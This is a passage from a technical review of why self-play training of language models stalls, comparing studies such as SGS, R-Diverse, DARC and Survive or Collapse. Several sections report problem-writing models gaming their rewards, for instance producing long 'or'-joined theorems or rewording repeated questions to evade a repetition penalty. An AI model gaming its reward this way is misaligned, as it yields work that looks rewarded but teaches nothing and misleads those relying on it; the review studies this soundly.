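Even a perfect learner could fail in R-Zero. With enough samples, the question "heads or tails?" would earn the highest possible reward because the solver's answers would split evenly, but the solver would learn nothing useful from it. The convergence theorems for SPIN and preference games don't cover R-Zero, since they assume fixed demonstrations or a fixed judge, while R-Zero's problems and labels both change as the models train.

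### A writer that games its reward

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces the plateau in this kind of self-play to the writer's reward. The experiments were in formal mathematics, where a program called Lean checks every proof, so wrong labels can't be the cause. The goal was to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible. In each round, the solver tries every theorem eight times. For each theorem it has never proved, the writer produces a simpler, related one for the solver to practice on.

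The writer's basic reward is one minus the share of successful attempts. It earns nothing if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Leaving out that last rule, a problem that the solver proves with probability p has an expected reward of

1 − p − (1 − p)^8

This is highest when p is about 26%. The formula depends only on p, so a useful stepping stone and a pointless problem of the same difficulty earn the same reward.

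Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), multiplies this reward by a score from a third model, the Guide. The Guide rates how relevant the new problem is to the unsolved theorem and how cleanly it is stated. All three models start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Bailey and colleagues estimated where each method would level off by fitting a curve to the share of theorems proved at least once. SGS passed the estimated ceiling of the strongest ordinary reinforcement-learning method in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own estimated ceiling was 7% higher. After 200 rounds, it had proved more of the theorems than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover could with four tries at each.

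The comparison with the larger model is uneven because the smaller model had by then made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem, and a theorem counted as proved if any attempt succeeded. Self-play had found many proofs, but the comparison doesn't show that the smaller model was better on a single attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning is a fairer baseline because its total counts repeated attempts in the same way.

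The experiments that removed parts of SGS are more useful for finding the cause:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full SGS | Estimated ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Estimated ceiling of 65.5% |
| Writer never trained | Better than ordinary reinforcement learning, worse than no Guide |
| No Guide, and the writer doesn't see the unsolved theorems | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
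| Solver trained with CISPO, another reinforcement-learning method | About the same ceiling as CISPO without self-play |

Without the Guide, the writer exploited its reward. Eventually, more than 80% of its problems had conclusions made of statements joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems, and the conclusions became almost ten times as long. The solver had more solvable problems to train on but proved fewer of the original theorems.

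The effect on the plateau was small, however. Removing the Guide lowered the estimated ceiling by 1.6 points, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Showing the writer the unsolved theorems mattered more. Without the Guide, the writer did clearly better than ordinary reinforcement learning when it was shown these theorems, but gave no improvement when it wasn't.

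Both changes concern the objective. More samples or better optimization would only help the writer find problems that earn a high reward and teach the solver nothing. But a flawed reward can be better than none, since the version without the Guide did better than the one whose writer never trained. The untrained writer kept producing the same kinds of problems, and the solver soon learned them.

The CISPO result suggests that the learner is the cause instead. The solver became almost deterministic, so it solved most problems either every time or never. Neither outcome earns the writer any reward, so the writer stopped learning too. This resembles the coverage collapse that can occur under REINFORCE. A solver that proved every theorem would be optimal under either update rule, so the difference must come from the path training takes.

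SGS still plateaus, but at a higher level, 67.1%. Some of the remaining theorems may be impossible to prove, because software translated them from ordinary language and the language model that screened them may have missed errors. SGS also needed human judgment. Bailey and colleagues read problems from a long test run and instructed the Guide to give lower scores to problems with the flaws they found.

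### Repetition behind varied wording

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for R-Zero's decline. On Qwen3-4B, R-Zero's average score on seven math benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only the wording of questions within one batch, so the model that writes the questions can avoid it by changing a problem about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels, or by reusing a question from an earlier round.

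The repetition penalty fell during training, even though the share of questions that GPT-4o, a separate model, classified as duplicates of earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%. R-Diverse adds a memory of past questions and penalizes new ones that resemble them. It also compares questions by the method needed to solve them, translating each into a short program and measuring how similar the programs are. With both changes, the score rose in all five rounds, to 52.6, and the share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%.

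The R-Diverse ablations are better evidence that repetition causes the decline than a simple comparison with R-Zero, because two different ways of reducing repetition each prevent most of the decline. The final score was 49.6 without the memory and 50.5 without the comparison of solution methods, so either remedy alone recovers about 7 of the 9.7 points that separate R-Zero from R-Diverse after five rounds. But the memory also gives the solver old questions to practice on, and removing only that practice lowered the score by 1.4 points, so some of the benefit may come from less forgetting.

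Even a writer that optimized the penalty perfectly could repeat the same few solution methods, because the penalty measures the wrong kind of variety.

### A target that moves

In *DARC*, Fan, Ye and Lin (2026) blame the way the question writer and the solver depend on each other. In their simplified setup, the solver has ability φ, a question has difficulty τ, and the chance of a correct answer is σ(φ − τ). The writer targets a 50% chance, while the solver's ability changes by a fixed amount each round.

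Suppose the solver's ability is 0 and the writer's questions have a difficulty of 0.3. The solver gets 43% right, so the writer lowers the difficulty to 0.2 to bring the score closer to 50%. If the solver's ability meanwhile rises to 0.5, it answers 57% of the new questions correctly, but it would have answered 55% of the old ones correctly. The writer's change has therefore moved the score further from 50%. Fan and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever the solver's improvement is larger than the writer's initial error in the same direction, even if there is no noise and the writer takes small steps.

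But the theorem doesn't predict a plateau. If the writer adapts fully to the latest solver each round, its questions stay one round out of date. If the solver improves by 0.5 per round, it would answer 62% of them correctly every round. The simplified model also assumes that the solver improves by the same amount whatever the questions are, so it can't show that badly matched questions stop the solver from learning.

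When Fan and colleagues reran R-Zero, the difficulty of the questions did swing. The fourth writer's questions were easier for every solver than the third's, and the fifth's were harder again. They blame training the writer against a solver that keeps changing, but SGS and R-Diverse also do this and succeed. In R-Diverse, the solver that each writer trained against answered between 47% and 51% of the new questions correctly in all five rounds, so the writer kept up well enough. A changing solver may make training less stable, but it isn't enough to cause a decline.

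DARC, their remedy, trains the writer against a fixed solver to produce questions at a requested difficulty. It then freezes the writer and trains the solver on a fixed set of questions, from easy to hard. On Qwen3-4B, the average math score rose from 53.1 to 66.7, compared with 61.1 for R-Zero. (These averages cover five benchmarks, so they can't be compared with the scores for R-Diverse.)

DARC also gives the writer outside documents, and a copy of the solver reads them when it produces the labels. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same documents, without any questions, reached 62.9, which is higher than R-Zero. The ablations lowered the math score by only 1.2 to 1.7 points, and all of them kept the fixed set of questions, so none tested the effect of a moving target. The closest comparison is with SPICE, a self-play method that Fan and colleagues ran with the same documents and prompts but with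 the two models still training together. It reached 63.6. Separating the models could explain at most DARC's remaining 3.1-point lead over SPICE, unless it also offset some disadvantage of DARC, and other differences between the methods may account for part of that lead.

### Wrong labels and badly posed problems

A solver that learns from its own most common answers can learn its own mistakes. Suppose it gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the training label is the majority answer among nine samples, it is wrong 73% of the time. With 99 samples, it is wrong about 98% of the time. More samples make the label more consistent but less accurate, so this is not sampling error.

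Filtering for agreement doesn't remove shared mistakes, because they also produce agreement. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own self-play method, whose average math score peaked in the fifth of seven rounds. Tests that a model writes for its own code have a similar weakness. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) cites research in which tests written after the code caught 14% of its faults, compared with 25% for independently written tests. Using another model as the judge may not help much either. The same paper cites evidence that wrong answers accepted by one model are often accepted by models from other families.

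#### The evidence from EasyRL

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) attributes a plateau in a method called EasyRL to accumulated label noise. The average math score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 37.1 after the first round to 40.3 after the third, and further rounds brought little gain or a decline. A model with 7 billion parameters rose from 45.3 to 50.6 before it also leveled off.

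EasyRL has no writer. It starts with 2,000 easy problems that have true answers and 18,000 harder ones given without answers, which the model gradually labels for itself. True answers to the harder problems do exist, so the noise account is easier to test here. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced EasyRL, reports two results that count against that account. The quality of the model's labels improved from round to round, and EasyRL scored higher than ordinary reinforcement learning that had true answers to the full dataset from the start.

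That comparison doesn't show why the score stopped rising after the third round, because the two runs were trained differently. The supply of useful problems could also have run out. A direct test would be to continue training the third-round model on the same problems with their true answers. If the score still stalled, wrong labels could not be the reason.

#### Changing the filter and the rewards separately

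*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a separating test than any other study of problem-writing models. The writer produces short Python programs with inputs, and the solver predicts the outputs. A filter accepts a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. The solver's reward depends either on the true output or on agreement among its own answers. The writer's reward depends on how often the solver fails to match either the true output or the output the writer supplied.

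They varied the filter and both rewards, then repeated the experiment in a small artificial language whose programs can't have ambiguous outputs. Qwen3-4B started at about 14% accuracy in Python and 53% in the artificial language.

| Filter | Solver's reward | Writer's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | True output | 67% | 63% |
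| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | True output | Claimed output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.7% | 18% |

With the filter on, rewarding agreement among the solver's own answers instead of a match with the true output lowered accuracy in Python by about 4 points and caused no collapse. Self-made labels alone therefore do not ruin training when the problems are well posed. With the filter off, accuracy in Python collapsed even when the reward used the true output. Many of the unfiltered programs had outputs that depended on chance, such as the order in which Python printed a set. Rewards based on such outputs carry little information, but that alone should leave accuracy near 14%. Accuracy fell to almost zero, which suggests that the solver learned something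 harmful from those programs.

In the artificial language, accuracy fell clearly only when the solver was rewarded for agreement. The solver could earn the full reward by always giving the same answer, whether or not it was correct. The improvements with the filter on are less certain there because each score comes from 150 problems, so the standard error is about 4 points, and the largest gain is 10 points.

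Pu and colleagues also let a controlled share of failed programs through the filter, with agreement as the solver's reward. With 5% admitted, test accuracy in Python barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%, but the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 65.1% with 20% admitted, but fell to 0.4% with 40%. The widening gap was therefore an early warning that test accuracy alone would not have provided.

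One result doesn't fit this pattern. When a run kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5%, its accuracy had dropped to 42% by step 450, compared with 67% for a run that kept the strict filter. Admitting 5% from the start had done almost no harm. Either the timing matters or individual runs vary a lot, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

The strict filter prevented collapse but not a plateau. Accuracy stopped rising after about 440 steps, and by the end fewer than 1% of the writer's programs entered the training pool. Bad data can't explain the plateau, which Pu and colleagues attribute to the writer's limited ability to produce new problems. They suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

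### Running out of new information

Two groups explain such plateaus by how much a model can still learn from its own output. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that a closed loop with a fixed model will eventually run out of patterns the model can learn. They recommend enlarging the model, using more computation per answer and bringing in outside information as training continues.

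In small experiments, Liu and colleagues measured learnable information by how much a model's predictions improved as it trained on the data. The amount rose and then fell as the solver got larger, and it fluctuated over rounds of self-play. This shows that the content of the data changes, but they didn't test whether enlarging a stalled model would make it improve again. The R-Zero results in *R-Diverse* weakly support their account. The 4-billion-parameter model lost about 6 points after its peak, and the 8-billion-parameter model lost fewer than 2. But a larger model also produces more accurate labels, so capacity may not explain the difference.

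Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, turn the idea into a warning signal. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how much harder the next round's text is for it to predict. If the small model fits the earlier data exactly, this difference equals

KL(new data ‖ old data) + entropy of new data − entropy of old data

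In a 15-round run of R-Zero, the signal reached zero in round 3, and accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 before falling to 28.9%. Accuracy also rose, leveled off and declined with five other methods, including SPIN and STaR. In all six runs, the signal fell below a preset threshold one to four rounds before the peak.

The signal is a useful warning, but it doesn't identify the cause. Suppose one round contains two kinds of problem in equal numbers and the next contains only one of them. The KL divergence is ln 2 and the entropy falls by ln 2, so the signal is zero even though half the variety has disappeared. The signal measures how unpredictable the new data are, not how much a model can learn from them. Random text, for example, would give a high signal, but a model can't learn anything useful from it.

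Running out of information also explains a plateau better than a decline. An exact learner with nothing left to learn would stay at the same accuracy. If it instead became more confident in its most common answers, its accuracy would approach that of a majority vote, which is usually higher than that of a single answer. The 14-point fall must have another cause, such as wrong labels or errors in the updates. Wang and colleagues found that the share of problems solved at least once in eight tries fell from 75.4% to 55.6% after the peak, so the model was losing correct solutions altogether.

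The proposed remedy combines early stopping with extra weight on unfamiliar examples. Early stopping alone raised the average math score from 50.2 to 52.5, and both together raised it to 53.6. Adding selected outside data brought a further 2.1 points, which is more relevant because early stopping helps whatever the cause of the decline. This gain shows that the model could still learn from new material, but not whether the same data would have prevented the decline in a longer run.

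### A collapse with a fixed target and correct labels

None of these accounts can explain the results in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026). The tasks were competitive programming problems from a fixed set, and a program graded the answers, so there was no writer, moving target or self-made label. In one run with Qwen-2.5-7B and REINFORCE, the share of problems solved on the first try rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Shorter runs with several random seeds showed a smaller rise and fall. Penalties for moving too far from earlier parameters or policies didn't prevent the fall.

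Lin calls this over-optimization, but it is more accurate to say that optimization failed, because the measure that collapsed was the one training was supposed to maximize. A perfect learner would have stayed at 81% or improved. Over-optimization usually means that a model keeps raising a flawed reward while its real performance falls.

Changing the update rule from REINFORCE to GRPO raised the average final score after ten training periods from 11.8% to 20.7%. But under both methods, the score fell about 17 points from its peak within each period. GRPO helped the model carry progress from one period to the next, but it didn't remove the cause of the collapse. Repeating the run from its peak with smaller steps and then with larger batches would help show whether step size or noise is responsible.

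This result also weakens the case for the other explanations. If a solver can collapse when trained on correct labels and a fixed set of problems, a decline in R-Zero doesn't by itself show that the problem writer or the labels caused it.

### Would a perfect learner stall too?

The right remedy for a stall depends on whether a perfect learner would have the same problem. Some stalls happen because training has reached its target, as the theorem predicts, and only a better target will bring further improvement. Others happen because training doesn't meet one of the theorem's idealized assumptions, and meeting it should help. The rest come from a wrong or moving target. More samples and better optimization don't fix these stalls and can make them worse.

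| Failure | Would a perfect learner have it? | How well do experiments isolate the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| SPIF levels off after three rounds | Yes, if it has matched its demonstrations | Not tested, because nobody measured the distance to the demonstrations |
| SPIN's gains shrink each round | Yes, if it has matched its demonstrations | Poorly, because the training schedule changed too |
| Writer games its reward (Bailey and colleagues) | Yes | Well, but the effect on the plateau is small |
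| Solver becomes almost deterministic (Bailey and colleagues) | No | Fairly well, by changing the solver's update rule |
| Writer repeats solution methods (Li and colleagues) | Yes | Fairly well, because either of two remedies helps |
| Writer trains against a changing solver (Fan and colleagues) | Yes, but it need not stop progress | Poorly, because the remedy also adds documents |
| Wrong labels in EasyRL (Yu and colleagues) | Yes | Poorly, and related results count against it |
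| Badly posed problems (Pu and colleagues) | Yes | Well, by changing the filter and the rewards separately |
| New information runs out (Wang and colleagues) | Yes, if the loop stays closed | Partly, by adding outside data |
| Collapse on a fixed task (Lin) | No | Partly, by changing the update rule |

Most explanations of why problem-writing systems fail concern the objective or the data. The idealizations in the convergence proofs therefore account for only part of what goes wrong, and even a perfect learner would need a better reward or better problems. That share may differ for methods with fixed demonstrations or a fixed judge, where the target doesn't depend on what a second model writes.

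Published studies seldom run the full separating test. Only two of the ten rows describe an experiment that changes the suspected cause while keeping nearly everything else the same, and in one of those two the effect on the final score was barely larger than the uncertainty. Most of the papers introduce a new method, so they mainly compare complete systems. Their ablations show which parts of the new method raise the score, but not why the older method failed.

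Some of the missing tests would take little extra work. Fan and colleagues already had a stronger model, DeepSeek-3.2, answer R-Zero's questions, but they used those answers only to measure accuracy. They could train one copy of R-Zero's best solver on those answers and another on its own majority votes, with the same questions and settings. If only the second copy got worse, wrong labels would be the likely cause. If both got worse, the next step would be to replace the questions.
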